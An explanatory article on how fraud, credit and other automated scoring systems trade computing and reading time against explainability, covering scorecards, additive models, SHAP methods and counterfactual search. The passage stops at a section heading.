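# Speed and explainability in automated decision scoring

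## How an automated decision is scored and what counts as explaining it

Automated decision scoring uses a computer model to give a case a number, then uses that number to decide what happens to the case. Banks score loan applications and card payments this way, online platforms score posts that may break their rules, and AI developers score the text that language models write. A model can produce a score within a few thousandths of a second, but an explanation may take longer to compute and even longer to read. Whether a system can provide both depends on what the score is used for, what kind of explanation people want, and how long they can wait.

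### One payment through a fraud system

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes the fraud system of a large online retailer, which it does not name. When a customer places an order, a random forest (a model that combines the outputs of many decision trees) scores the transaction from 0 to 1000, with higher scores meaning a greater risk of fraud. The system approves orders that score under 500 without further checks (82.1% of all transactions) and rejects those above 617 (3.2%). Human fraud analysts review at least one order in seven. They receive the orders that score in between, as well as some outside that range that trip the retailer's own rules of thumb, which account for 6.2% of transactions.

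The score is the number that the model gives a case. A threshold is a score at which the automatic decision changes. This retailer has two, at 500 and 617, and the scores between them form the review band. The score need not be a probability. The researchers studied the review band, and about 15% of the transactions in their data were fraudulent, so a score of 550 out of 1000 did not mean a 55% chance of fraud. It meant that the order ranked as riskier than most and fell within the review band.

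The threshold is separate from the score, and the decision depends on both. In *KONTOGRAPH*, a student preprint about a money-laundering detector run on simulated bank payments, Abolfadl (2026) converted a trained model from one file format to another. The conversion changed the average score by less than one ten-millionth, but it altered the decision on 774 of 303,129 payments and raised the number of alerts by 12%. This happened because the threshold was very low (about 0.0004) and tiny rounding differences pushed payments across it. For those 774 payments, even an accurate explanation of the score would have left out what changed the decision.

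An analyst at the retailer sees the billing and shipping addresses, the items in the basket, technical details such as the location of the buyer's IP address, and the history of the card or account. The analyst can approve the order, reject it or escalate it to a senior colleague, who may do more research or contact the customer. Escalation is much more likely to lead to the right answer, but it takes far longer.

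### How long the machine may take

Latency is the time between a request for a prediction and the answer. *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (2017) distinguishes it from throughput, the number of requests a system can handle at once. Adding computers raises throughput but does not necessarily shorten a single customer's wait.

The clearest first-hand figure for card payments comes from Feedzai, a fraud-detection company whose staff also co-wrote the retailer study. *Interleaved Sequence RNNs for Fraud Detection* (Branco, Abreu and colleagues, 2020) states that Feedzai's system may take at most 200 milliseconds at the 99.999th percentile, depending on the client and the use, which means that no more than one transaction in 100,000 may take longer. In that time, the system must run the model, look up past transactions and apply the client's business rules. A typical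 Feedzai set-up averages only 2 to 3 milliseconds, so almost all of the allowance is for rare slow cases. In the paper's tests, for example, writing a card's updated history to disk took 0.05 milliseconds on average but about 399 milliseconds at the 99.999th percentile, and the engineers moved this step so that customers don't have to wait for it.

*Railgun* (Gomes, Oliveirinha and colleagues, 2021), also from Feedzai, gives a similar requirement of under 250 milliseconds at the 99.9th percentile and justifies it by customer experience. These are one supplier's commitments and targets, and the card networks have their own limits. Under Mastercard's *Transaction Processing Rules* (2025), if a bank answers too late, the transaction times out and passes to Mastercard's Stand-In Processing or another substitute, and the bank is liable for whatever Stand-In approves. Mastercard sets the exact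 time limits in separate technical manuals. Visa describes cardholders' banks as approving or declining "within seconds", which is much looser than 200 milliseconds, though that period also has to cover the messages between merchant, network and bank.

One organisation may compute a score and another act on it. Visa's Advanced Authorization service scores payments from 1 to 99 and sends the score to the cardholder's bank, which makes the decision, according to PaymentsJournal's *Using Artificial Intelligence, Visa Is Combatting Fraud*. A sponsored Axios article, *Minute by minute*, gives a scoring time of 20 milliseconds for a different Visa tool, which looks for criminals testing stolen account numbers. A bank that refuses a payment based on such a score may have to explain a number it did not calculate.

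### Kinds of explanation

An explanation is any account of why a case got its score. The table gives five common kinds of explanation for one declined payment. The examples are invented, except the rule, which paraphrases one from Gomes and colleagues.

| Kind of explanation | What it might look like |
|---|---|
| Points | New delivery address, 40 points; foreign internet address, 25; order placed at night, 10. Total 75, limit 70. |
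| Feature attribution | The new delivery address raised the score by 90. Two years of earlier orders lowered it by 35. |
| Counterfactual | With delivery to the usual address, the same order would have scored below the threshold. |
| Rule | If there are more than four transactions on this card in five minutes, block the transaction. |
| Written reason | The order is going to a new address, and the buyer appears to be in a country where this customer has never shopped. |

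Points and feature attributions look alike on a screen but are calculated differently. A points scorecard reaches its score by adding up the points, so anyone who can see the points can see the whole calculation. This makes it a directly interpretable model. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) lists the families of models that researchers usually call directly interpretable: linear models with few inputs, decision trees, rule lists and additive models, which sum a separate contribution from each input. The paper also cites a fair criticism of such lists, that two models from the same family may not be equally easy to read. For example, a decision tree with thousands of branches is harder to read than one with only a few.

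Nobody can read a random forest in this way. A person could follow any one of its trees, but the score combines many of them, and the retailer's model could draw on 111 inputs. A separate method has to work out afterwards which inputs mattered, and its output is called a post-hoc explanation. In the experiments at the retailer, analysts saw a post-hoc explanation called a feature attribution. It showed the six inputs with the largest effect on the score, in red if they pushed it towards fraud and in green if they pulled it away. Jesus and colleagues tested only post-hoc methods because they were working with a live production system and had no permission to change its model.

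An explanation that comes from a separate calculation can be wrong about the model. Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what produced the score. Researchers measure it directly, by comparing the predictions of the simplified model behind the explanation with those of the real one, or indirectly, by testing whether people who have seen explanations get better at guessing the model's output. A correctly implemented scorecard has complete fidelity by construction, but the fidelity of a post-hoc explanation has to be measured, and the measurement can mislead. Abolfadl trained a fast explainer to imitate a slow one and got an agreement of 0.904 on the five most important items, where 1 is perfect. He then noticed that the typical case had only one item to choose from, so the two explainers could hardly have disagreed, and he correctly reports the figure as uninformative.

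Gomes and colleagues describe how this problem can affect even rules, which state exactly what the system should do. Recounting a card's transactions over the last five minutes at every payment takes a lot of computation at high volume. Many data systems reduce the work by keeping a set of fixed five-minute windows that start, say, one minute apart. Five payments can fall within five minutes of each other without any single window containing all five, and then the rule in the table does not fire. In that case the system does not apply the rule as written, because engineers took a shortcut to keep latency low.

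Some designers like counterfactuals because a reader can check part of them. Abolfadl prefers statements of the form "removing these two payments moves the score below threshold" for investigators, because they can compare such a statement with the account, but not a feature attribution. However, the account can only confirm that the two payments exist. To confirm that the score would have dropped without them, an investigator has to run the model again.

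### Who wants the reason, and when

Jesus and colleagues point out that people who deal with the same model need different explanations because they have different goals, knowledge and possible actions. Scored decisions involve four such kinds of people.

A customer at checkout gets an answer within seconds at most, and mainly needs to know whether to try another card. Requests for a proper reason tend to come later. SeamlessChex's *Visa Chargeback Rules*, a vendor's guide rather than Visa's own rulebook, lists a limit of 120 days for cardholders to dispute a charge as fraud and 30 days for merchants to respond. A computer could take all night to produce an explanation for such a dispute without delaying anyone, though some laws set their own deadlines.

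The reviewer has to use the explanation while the case is open. Average decision times at the retailer ranged from 51 to 79 seconds, depending on what the screen showed. Those averages include a ten-minute penalty that Amarasinghe and colleagues assumed for each escalated order. At that pace, a reviewer could take in an attribution of about six lines at most. In interviews afterwards, the analysts asked for explanations they could easily check against the rest of the data.

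An auditor may arrive months after the decision and want to know whether the system followed its own policy across thousands of cases. A reasoning trace, which is a record of the steps that led to a decision, such as the rules that fired, helps answer that question. The auditor can wait longest for an explanation, but the record has to exist from the start. Models and the account histories that feed them change, so an explanation reconstructed a year later may not describe the system that made the decision. Abolfadl's design handles this by logging the model version, the set of inputs in use and the explanation shown at the moment of each decision. It links each entry to the previous one so that tampering can be detected.

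Developers want to find faults and can usually spend days doing so. They need to trace the inputs as well as the calculation, because even a perfectly faithful explanation of the model's behaviour can rest on wrong data. Automated tests on Abolfadl's system found a database query error that credited every account with one earlier payment when it had none. An attribution that cited "one previous payment" as a reason for the score would have described the model's behaviour correctly but been false about the customer.

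### Two meanings of speed

In automated decision scoring, "speed" can mean the machine's computing time, a fifth of a second, or the reviewer's decision time, a minute or so. An explanation affects the two differently.

Computing time is a problem when the explanation has to be ready before the automated decision goes out. Abolfadl set a limit of 200 milliseconds for the score and explanation together, well inside the ten seconds that EU law allows for an instant euro transfer. His slow explainer, which repeatedly alters the inputs and measures how the score changes, took a median of 575.6 milliseconds per case, nearly three times the limit. The fast imitation of it took 2.38 milliseconds. At a checkout, that difference determines whether the explanation can be ready in time, but an analyst about to spend a minute on the case would barely notice it.

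Reading an explanation takes the analyst's attention, even when generating it takes no noticeable computing time. The explanation is worth reading only if it shortens the search through the rest of the screen or leads to a better decision. Amarasinghe and colleagues found that scores made their analysts faster and that adding explanations slowed them down again, so designers, who often hope for both benefits, need to test for them.

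People who talk about the drawbacks of explainability usually have a different conflict in mind from these two, which is that a model simple enough to read may predict less accurately than a complex one. Jesus and colleagues assert that simpler models generally have "much lower predictive accuracy" than tree ensembles or deep neural networks, though they did not test this themselves. If they are right, a firm that insists on a readable model will miss more fraud and wrongly refuse more customers, however much time it has. A post-hoc explanation avoids this loss of accuracy because it leaves the complex model and its score unchanged, but it takes time and raises doubts about fidelity.

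*A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) notes that complex features and models cause high latency, which researchers often overlook although it matters a great deal in commercial systems. The effect is not always large, since the neural network that Branco and colleagues tested averaged about 4 milliseconds per prediction. But a short scorecard is about as quick to compute as a model can be and needs no second calculation to explain its score, so the case against using one has to rest on accuracy.

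## Scoring models that can be read directly

The main directly interpretable models for scored decisions are the points scorecard, the rule list and the generalised additive model. There are doubts about whether they predict well enough and whether people can really read them.

### Scorecards, rule lists and additive models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) reproduces a points scorecard that predicts whether police will arrest a released prisoner within three years. Three of its five lines each add a point for something in the person's arrest record. Another adds a point for release between the ages of 18 and 24, and the last subtracts a point for release at 40 or older. A table converts the total to a risk of arrest, from 11.9% at −1 to 95.3% at 4. Each extra point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7. A program called RiskSLIM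 chose the lines and their point values from data, using only whole numbers from −10 to 10.

A rule list is a chain of if-then statements, and the first one that fits a case decides it. Rudin gives an example that the CORELS algorithm found in data from Broward County, Florida. This list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The explanation for a prediction is the rule that applied and the fact that no earlier rule did.

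A generalised additive model extends the idea of the scorecard to smooth curves:

score = base + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The base is a constant, each x is an input, and each f is a function that turns its input into a contribution to the score. The curve of each function can take any shape. For example, the contribution of credit utilisation (the share of a credit limit that a customer is using) might stay flat up to 30% and then climb steeply, and anyone could see this on a chart. A scorecard is the special case in which every curve is a staircase with a few steps. The version of this model that recent studies test most often is the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which stores its curves as lookup tables. It can also include terms that depend on two inputs, which a designer can draw as a contour map.

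Explaining a score from one of these models takes almost no extra computing time. An additive model calculates each input's contribution to produce the score, so the system only has to store and sort those numbers, 20 of them for a model with 20 inputs. Abolfadl's slow explainer, by contrast, took more than half a second per case.

The extra time goes into training the model, which a bank does before using it to score customers, so customers don't wait for it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those that explicitly search for a small model take much longer to train. In tests reported in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026), an EBM took 2.3 seconds to train on average, against 0.4 seconds for LightGBM, a popular program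 for boosted trees (models that add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it).

### Choosing reasons from points

Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender in the United States that refuses an application must give the specific, principal reasons. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. Lenders usually pick from a list of standard phrases called reason codes. With a scorecard, this means deciding which lines lost the applicant the most points, and there is more than one way to work that out.

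Take an invented scorecard with a pass mark of 180. The applicant scores 120, and the lender refuses the loan.

| Input | Applicant's points | Maximum | Average | Below maximum | Below average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 110 | 60 | 70 | 20 |
| Credit utilisation | 30 | 90 | 70 | 60 | 40 |
| Account age | 50 | 60 | 45 | 10 | −5 |
| Total | 120 | 260 | 175 | 140 | 55 |

If the lender ranks the inputs by how far they fall below the maximum, payment history comes first, at 70 points. If it ranks them by how far they fall below the average, utilisation comes first, at 40 points. Account age is the third reason under the first method but is not a reason under the second, because the applicant scores above average on it.

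Both rankings are correct arithmetic on the same scorecard, but they answer different questions. The distance from the maximum tells the applicant where the most points remain to be gained. The distance from the average tells the applicant what set this application apart from others. (Shapley values, a post-hoc method covered in the next section, also measure from an average.)

A lender that prefers averages must also choose which applicants to average. Suppose applicants who only just passed averaged 80 points for payment history, 60 for utilisation and 40 for account age. This applicant is 40 points below the average for payment history and 30 below for utilisation, so payment history again ranks first.

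Neither method accounts for what the applicant can change. Paying down a card may take a month, whereas a missed payment stays on the record for years. Rudin raises this problem with counterfactuals, noting that the most useful one describes the change that is easiest for the applicant to make and that lenders rarely know which change that is.

Rule-based models avoid the ranking but have a similar problem. Rudin describes a loan model in which an applicant is refused for meeting any one condition, such as having both a recent missed payment and a high share of accounts in arrears. The model might contain hundreds of conditions, but the lender needs to show the applicant only one that applies. An applicant who meets two conditions but is told about only one could fix that one, apply again and be refused again. So a lender with a fully readable model still needs a policy for choosing which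 reasons to give, and an auditor needs to know which policy was in force.

### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that developers should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of building black boxes and explaining them afterwards. She uses "black box" to mean a model that is secret or too complicated for anyone to understand.

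Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot match the model everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model on 90% of cases is wrong on the other 10%, and the reader cannot tell which cases those are. An explanation can also predict the score well but give the wrong reasons. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused the tool of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so the simple model could have found a link with race even if COMPAS never used it.

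This argument works best against explanations that try to imitate a whole model. A counterfactual is a claim about one case, and anyone who can run the model can check whether it is exactly true. Rudin's objection to counterfactuals concerns cost to the applicant, and it would apply to a readable model too.

She also points to mistakes in daily use. COMPAS does not include the seriousness of the current charge, and she suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge with a readable model would see the omission and could allow for it. COMPAS also needs more than 130 inputs, so if clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all questionnaires will contain at least one error (about 73% if the errors are independent).

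None of this would persuade a bank that expected to lose money on a weaker model, so the case for readable models depends heavily on Rudin's claim that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is largely a myth. She makes this claim mainly about structured data with meaningful inputs, such as tables with columns for income or number of missed payments. On the Broward County data, the short rule list had similar error rates to COMPAS. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that asked entrants to build a black box for predicting defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that readable models performed as well as the black boxes, and an additive model from a team that included her won one of the prizes.

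Rudin explains such results by arguing that limited data usually allow many different models to perform almost equally well. She calls this collection a Rashomon set, and argues that if it is large, it probably contains at least one simple model. The argument does not guarantee that a readable model exists, and Rudin accepts that finding one can be a hard computing problem. She adds that a readable model helps developers find faults in their data. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on the same data, while correcting the data after reading the results led to significant improvements.

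Rudin suggests two rules for governments. One would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. The other, weaker rule would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. It would be easier to apply, because nobody would have to decide when two models count as equally accurate, and it would still show the public the size of the trade-off.

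### What readable models cost in accuracy

The comparison with COMPAS is a poor test of modern machine learning because experts designed COMPAS by hand. Recent benchmark studies are a better test. Krishnamoorthy compared the AUC of six methods on 24 real datasets from areas such as credit risk, marketing and health. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case, such as a borrower who defaults, above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

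| Model | Type | Average AUC | Parts to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 0.9094 | 3,051 |
| EBM | Additive, with some pairs of inputs | 0.9080 | 2,278 |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 0.9079 | 1,674 |
| RuleFit | Weighted rules | 0.9003 | 133 |
| IAIML-R | Weighted short patterns | 0.9002 | 140 |
| IAIML-A | Weighted patterns and pairs | 0.8980 | 134 |

The EBM's AUC was 0.0014 lower than LightGBM's, so it ranked about 14 fewer pairs correctly in every 10,000. The three compact models' AUCs were about 0.01 lower. Both gaps are small compared with the variation between datasets (standard deviation above 0.08). However, AUC summarises performance over all thresholds, so a bank would still need to compare the models at its own threshold.

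Other studies mostly agree. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2024), Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues compared seven additive models with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and concluded that there is no strict trade-off on tabular data. In *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues used 300 datasets to test an additive model with a term for every pair of inputs. It ranked 11th of 29 models at predicting quantities and 7th of 32 at classifying cases. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), an EBM with only four selected interactions ranked ahead of XGBoost on average across a collection of regression datasets.

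Additive models without pairs perform less well. In *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), they performed worse than XGBoost, and a new method that lets an input's curve change with the value of another input typically closed only about a third of the gap. Dimitriadis and colleagues also got worse results when they left the pairs out.

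In most of these papers, the researchers promote their own method, and Rudin warns that researchers tend to tune their own methods more carefully than competing ones. The EBM result in Krishnamoorthy's table is more convincing because the EBM was a competing method and beat Krishnamoorthy's own models.

Stronger models exist than the boosted trees in that table. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 types of model on 51 carefully chosen datasets and found that the best results generally came from blending many tuned versions of one model. Two neural networks and LightGBM, each blended this way, took the top three places. On small datasets, TabPFNv2, a neural network trained in advance to handle new tables, won by a large margin. The gap between an EBM and the best available model may therefore be wider than 0.0014. But blends take longer to produce a prediction,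 so a payment system that must answer within a fifth of a second may not be able to use the most accurate one.

TabArena also leaves out data that change over time, as fraud data do. Dimitriadis and colleagues tested one kind of change by training models without a region of the data and then testing them on that region. On 18 of 22 datasets, their additive model lost less accuracy than LightGBM. Its average advantage was 0.247 in R², the share of variation that a model explains, but two datasets account for more than 60% of that advantage. Without them, the average is about 0.10. The result is encouraging, but fraudsters who change their behaviour to get past a system cause a different kind of change in the data.

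Jesus and colleagues' claim that simpler models have "much lower predictive accuracy" therefore looks too strong for additive models with pairs, at least on ordinary tables. It may be fairer for logistic regression, the oldest method and the traditional choice of lenders. According to *The dual quest for interpretability and performance in credit scoring* (2025), logistic regression is easy to read but may predict less well than tree ensembles. These benchmarks are also weak evidence about models like the one that Branco and colleagues tested, which processes a card's payments in sequence. An additive model can do the same job only if someone first turns that sequence into columns, such as the number of payments in the last hour.

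### Where readable models break down

Additive models can fail when the effect of one input depends on another. Suppose an order is risky if only one of the buyer's internet address and the delivery address is abroad, but safe if both are (the customer has moved) or neither is. An additive model gives each address one number of points for being at home and another for being abroad, then adds the points for the two addresses. The two risky cases together use each of these four values once, and so do the two safe cases. The two risky scores therefore have the same total as the two safe scores, so the model cannot score both risky orders above both safe ones.

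Adding a term for a pair of inputs lets a model capture their interaction, if the model can find the right pair. Krishnamoorthy hid two such pairs among 100 inputs in an artificial dataset. The EBM scored 0.956, IAIML-A scored 0.960 and XGBoost scored 0.881, so complex models do not always handle interactions better. When the answer depended on groups of three inputs, all six methods did little better than guessing.

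Each added term also gives people more to read. The online retailer's fraud model in the first section could draw on 111 inputs, which form 6,105 possible pairs, too many for anyone to study as contour maps. In Krishnamoorthy's counts, even a selective EBM can be large, with more lookup-table cells on average than XGBoost has leaves (the end points of its trees). The comparison is rough, as Krishnamoorthy acknowledges, because the EBM's cells form charts of one or two inputs, which are easier to follow than leaves scattered over many trees. Size also matters less for a single decision, since each case uses only one cell from each chart, so a customer may get a short, exact list of reasons from a model that an auditor would need days to read.

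The charts can also be hard to interpret. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the contour maps of pairs are often too irregular for a practitioner to check against knowledge of the field. His alternative limits every map to a bell-shaped hump. On six datasets, its accuracy was comparable to that of standard additive models and close to that of models with unrestricted pairs. Dimitriadis and colleagues found that some of their own charts had steep bends in regions with no data. Such a chart shows exactly how the model behaves there, but no data support that behavior.

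Correlated inputs make the reasons less stable. Credit utilisation and total card debt tend to rise together, so one scorecard might take 40 points from an applicant for utilisation and another might take 20 for each of the two. Both could give every applicant nearly the same total and predict equally well, yet they would give different reasons for a refusal. Rudin regards this freedom as an advantage, because experts can choose the version that makes most sense to them. But the reason an applicant receives then depends partly on a choice the lender made when building the model.

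Text and images are harder still, because their raw inputs mean little on their own. No single pixel deserves points, and a scorecard that gave points for threatening words would score a threat and a victim's report of it alike. For images, Rudin describes a neural network that compares parts of a picture with parts of training examples, such as the head or throat of a particular species of sparrow, and adds up the similarities. Its accuracy was close to that of the networks it was based on. A person can read the sum, but not the learned calculation that determines how similar two parts are.

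## Explaining a complex model's score after it is computed

A firm that uses a complex model needs a second calculation to explain a score. In most methods, a program changes or removes some of a case's inputs, runs the model again and records how the score changes. One run may take a fraction of a millisecond, but a single explanation can require thousands of runs.

### Dividing a score among the inputs

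The best-known methods for tabular data use Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way for the members of a group to share what they earn together. Each member receives the average amount that they add on joining, taken over every order in which the group could form. In a scoring model the inputs are the members, and they share the difference between the case's score and a starting score, which is often the average score. The share of input i is

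φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

n is the number of inputs, S is a set of inputs that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The sum runs over every such set, including the empty one. v(S) is the average score when the inputs in S have the case's values and the others could be anything. The second bracket is the change in this average score when input i is added to S. The first bracket is the fraction of all possible orders of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

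In an invented example, a payment has two inputs, a new delivery address (A) and a foreign internet address (B). The average payment scores 0.02. Payments with A score 0.10 on average, payments with B score 0.06, and this payment, which has both, scores 0.40.

| Order | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08 | 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 |
| B first, then A | 0.40 − 0.06 = 0.34 | 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.04 |
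| Average | 0.21 | 0.17 |

The two shares add up to 0.38, the whole rise from 0.02 to 0.40. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) give the main argument for dividing scores this way in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*. They require that the shares add up to the score, that missing inputs get nothing, and that an input's share never fall when the model changes so that the input matters more. Once v is defined, Shapley values are the only additive shares that meet all three conditions. They call the result SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which is also the name of the software that most people use.

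A alone adds 0.08 and B alone adds 0.04. The remaining 0.26 appears only when the two occur together, and the formula splits it equally, 0.13 to each. An analyst who sees only the resulting shares, 0.21 and 0.17, cannot tell that either address alone would have raised the score only a little. The same paper defines SHAP interaction values, which give the joint part separately but take far more computing.

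With two inputs, there are only four sets to evaluate. The retailer's fraud model that Jesus and colleagues studied could use 111 inputs, which form 2¹¹¹ sets, or about 2.6 × 10³³. A computer that evaluated a billion sets every second would take more than 80 million billion years to explain one payment. So a practical method has to produce an estimate or exploit the model's structure.

### Estimating the shares by sampling

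KernelSHAP works with any model and estimates the shares from a random sample of sets of inputs. For each set, it keeps the case's own values for the inputs in the set, fills in the others from a background sample of past cases, and averages the scores. It then finds the shares that best reproduce those averages when added together, while requiring all the shares to sum to the full change in score. Sets with very few inputs, or nearly all of them, count most in this calculation.

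Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, measured how many evaluations KernelSHAP needs to match the accuracy of their proposed faster method. On three tables of data about incomes, bankruptcies and news articles, with 12 to 96 inputs, it needed 1,200 to 2,000 evaluations per case. Pairing each sampled set of inputs with its opposite (all the inputs the set left out) reduced this to between 250 and 1,000, and the best sampling method they tried needed 200 to 500.

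Each evaluation took only one model run because the stand-in model was trained to accept missing inputs. The usual approach averages over a background sample instead, so 2,000 sets and 100 background cases require 200,000 runs for one explanation. Computers can process these runs in large batches, but explaining a slow model's score still takes a very long time.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) also replaces the model with a simple sum, but it fits the sum to randomly altered copies of the case and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. Someone has to decide what counts as close, and the resulting shares need not add up to the score. Jesus and colleagues found that LIME's standard settings did not work well on the retailer's model. Only raising the number of altered copies improved LIME's own measure of fit, and they settled on 5,000 copies per payment.

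Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) accept in *Explainable AI for Trees* that computing times like these are often bearable for a single decision, but they are a bigger problem for an auditor who wants explanations for a whole dataset. The researchers estimated that accurate sampling for their study of kidney patients, which had 333 inputs, would have taken almost two days of processor time, and interaction values for the same patients more than three years.

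### The shortcut for tree models

The shares can be calculated much faster for models built from decision trees. A leaf ten levels down a tree depends on at most ten inputs, so the other inputs don't affect what that leaf contributes, however many there are. TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses this by working down each tree and considering all the sets of inputs at once. At each branch, sets that contain the tested input follow the case's own value, while the others go both ways, weighted by the proportion of training cases that went each way. TreeSHAP tracks the fraction of the sets of each size that reaches each leaf, and calculates the shares from those fractions. The model's score is a sum over its trees, so the shares from separate trees can be added.

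The work is of the order of

T × L × D²

where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in any tree and D the greatest depth. Going through every set directly would take T × L × 2ⁿ steps. In the 2018 paper, TreeSHAP explained a prediction from a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 inputs in 0.08 seconds. That would use up two-fifths of the 200 milliseconds that Feedzai allows for an entire payment decision, so TreeSHAP isn't automatically fast enough for a checkout.

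Many fraud models are much smaller than the one in the 2018 test. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tuned a boosted-tree model on real card payments at Feedzai. The tuned model had 50 trees, each with at most six leaves and three levels. The formula gives 2,700 for this model, compared with about 100 million for the 2018 model if its trees were full. The formula is only a rough guide to running time, but it suggests that explaining a score from the smaller model should take microseconds, less time than fetching the data. A random forest of deep trees can be slow to explain even if each tree runs quickly.

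Graphics processors can speed up TreeSHAP because they process many branches and many cases at the same time. This is mainly useful for explaining large batches, such as when an auditor reviews a year of refusals. A single payment gives the processor less work to do in parallel, and sending the data to it takes time. Interaction values benefit more because computing them multiplies the work by the number of inputs. For the model in the 2018 test, that would turn 0.08 seconds into about 8 seconds.

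TreeSHAP also has no sampling noise. Neither does TreeInterpreter, an older and simpler method for trees, which follows the case down the tree and credits each input with the change in average score at the branch where the tree tests it. In effect, it considers only one order of adding the inputs, the order of the branches, so its answer can be poor even though it is fast and repeatable.

Lundberg and colleagues show what can go wrong with a small model of disease risk. The model gives a patient with both fever and cough a risk of 80 and everyone else 0, so the average is 20 if all four combinations are equally common. The tree tests for fever first, which raises the average to 40, and then for cough, which raises it to 80. TreeInterpreter therefore gives 20 points to fever and 40 to cough, although the two play identical parts. Shapley values give them 30 each. (When the researchers asked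 34 people to divide the 60 points, equal halves were the most popular answer.)

Now suppose the model adds 10 points for any patient with a cough. Cough matters more than before, so the tree tests for it first. The share TreeInterpreter assigns to cough drops from 40 to 25, while cough's Shapley value rises from 30 to 35. A fraud team using TreeInterpreter to compare two versions of its model could therefore conclude that an input had become less important when it had become more important.

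### Training a network to produce explanations

Neural networks have no decision-tree branches to follow. Jethani and colleagues' FastSHAP does most of the computation in advance by training a second network that takes a case and outputs each input's share of the score in one pass.

FastSHAP trains such a network by reusing the idea behind KernelSHAP. This avoids having to calculate correct Shapley values for thousands of cases for the network to imitate, which would be very slow. In each training step, the program picks a case and a random set of inputs, adds up the network's predicted shares for that set, and compares the total with the change in score that the set actually produces. It then adjusts the network to reduce the difference. The researchers prove that a sufficiently flexible network with enough data would produce exact Shapley values. At the end, the program can divide any gap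 between the sum of the shares and the actual change in score equally among the inputs, which they prove brings the estimates closer to the true values.

The researchers timed the methods on 1,000 small images. FastSHAP took 0.04 minutes, or about 2.4 milliseconds per image, while KernelSHAP took 453.69 minutes, or about 27 seconds per image. But training FastSHAP first took 693.57 minutes, more than eleven hours. Including training, FastSHAP saves time over KernelSHAP only after about 1,500 images. DeepSHAP, an approximation designed for neural networks, took 5.39 minutes for the 1,000 images, so FastSHAP would save time over it only after about 130,000 images. A payment firm processes that many cases quickly, but it may have to retrain the explainer each time it updates the fraud model.

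Abolfadl's fast explainer belongs to the same family, as do the networks that Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained in 2026 to produce eight versions of the Shapley value. The versions differ in how they fill in missing inputs. They take the same time to run, which allowed a fair comparison, but they are not equally accurate. The researchers checked each network against a long run of KernelSHAP, across five datasets and two kinds of model. The network's most important input matched KernelSHAP's in 90% of cases when missing inputs were set to zero, 63% when they were filled in from similar past cases, and 53% when they came from a search for counterfactuals.

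The paper describes this agreement as high. That seems fair for the simplest versions, but an explanation that gives the wrong main reason almost half the time would be hard to defend to a customer. Agreement on the top five inputs looks better, at 70% even for the counterfactual version. However, one of the five datasets has only six inputs, so any two lists of five must share at least four.

This kind of network always gives the same answer for the same case. This is convenient for an audit log, but the log will also contain the network's errors, and finding them requires running a slower method on a sample of cases.

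### Searching for a counterfactual

Checking a counterfactual takes only one run of the model, but finding one is much harder because it requires choosing which inputs to change and what values to give them. The number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of inputs.

If each of the retailer's 111 inputs has ten alternative values, there are 1,110 ways to change one input, 610,500 ways to change two and about 222 million ways to change three. At a million model runs a second, trying every change to three inputs would take nearly four minutes. Many of the results would be useless because they would make an account younger than its first payment or require a customer to become ten years older. To exclude these, a search needs rules about which inputs can change and what else has to change with them. It also needs a measure of how big a change is, and different measures lead to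 different answers.

Practical programs start from a guess and improve it step by step, or borrow values from similar cases that got the other decision. This is much faster than trying every possible change, but the program may miss a smaller change that would also have worked. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, who used a search program called DiCE, call this kind of search computationally demanding and warn that its results vary a lot.

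The search gets much easier when only a few changes make sense. For a money-laundering alert on an account with 20 payments, there are only 210 ways to remove one or two of them, and a fast model can score them all. This is another reason to use the statements about removed payments that Abolfadl prefers for investigators.

### A 33-fold speed-up, and what it was faster than

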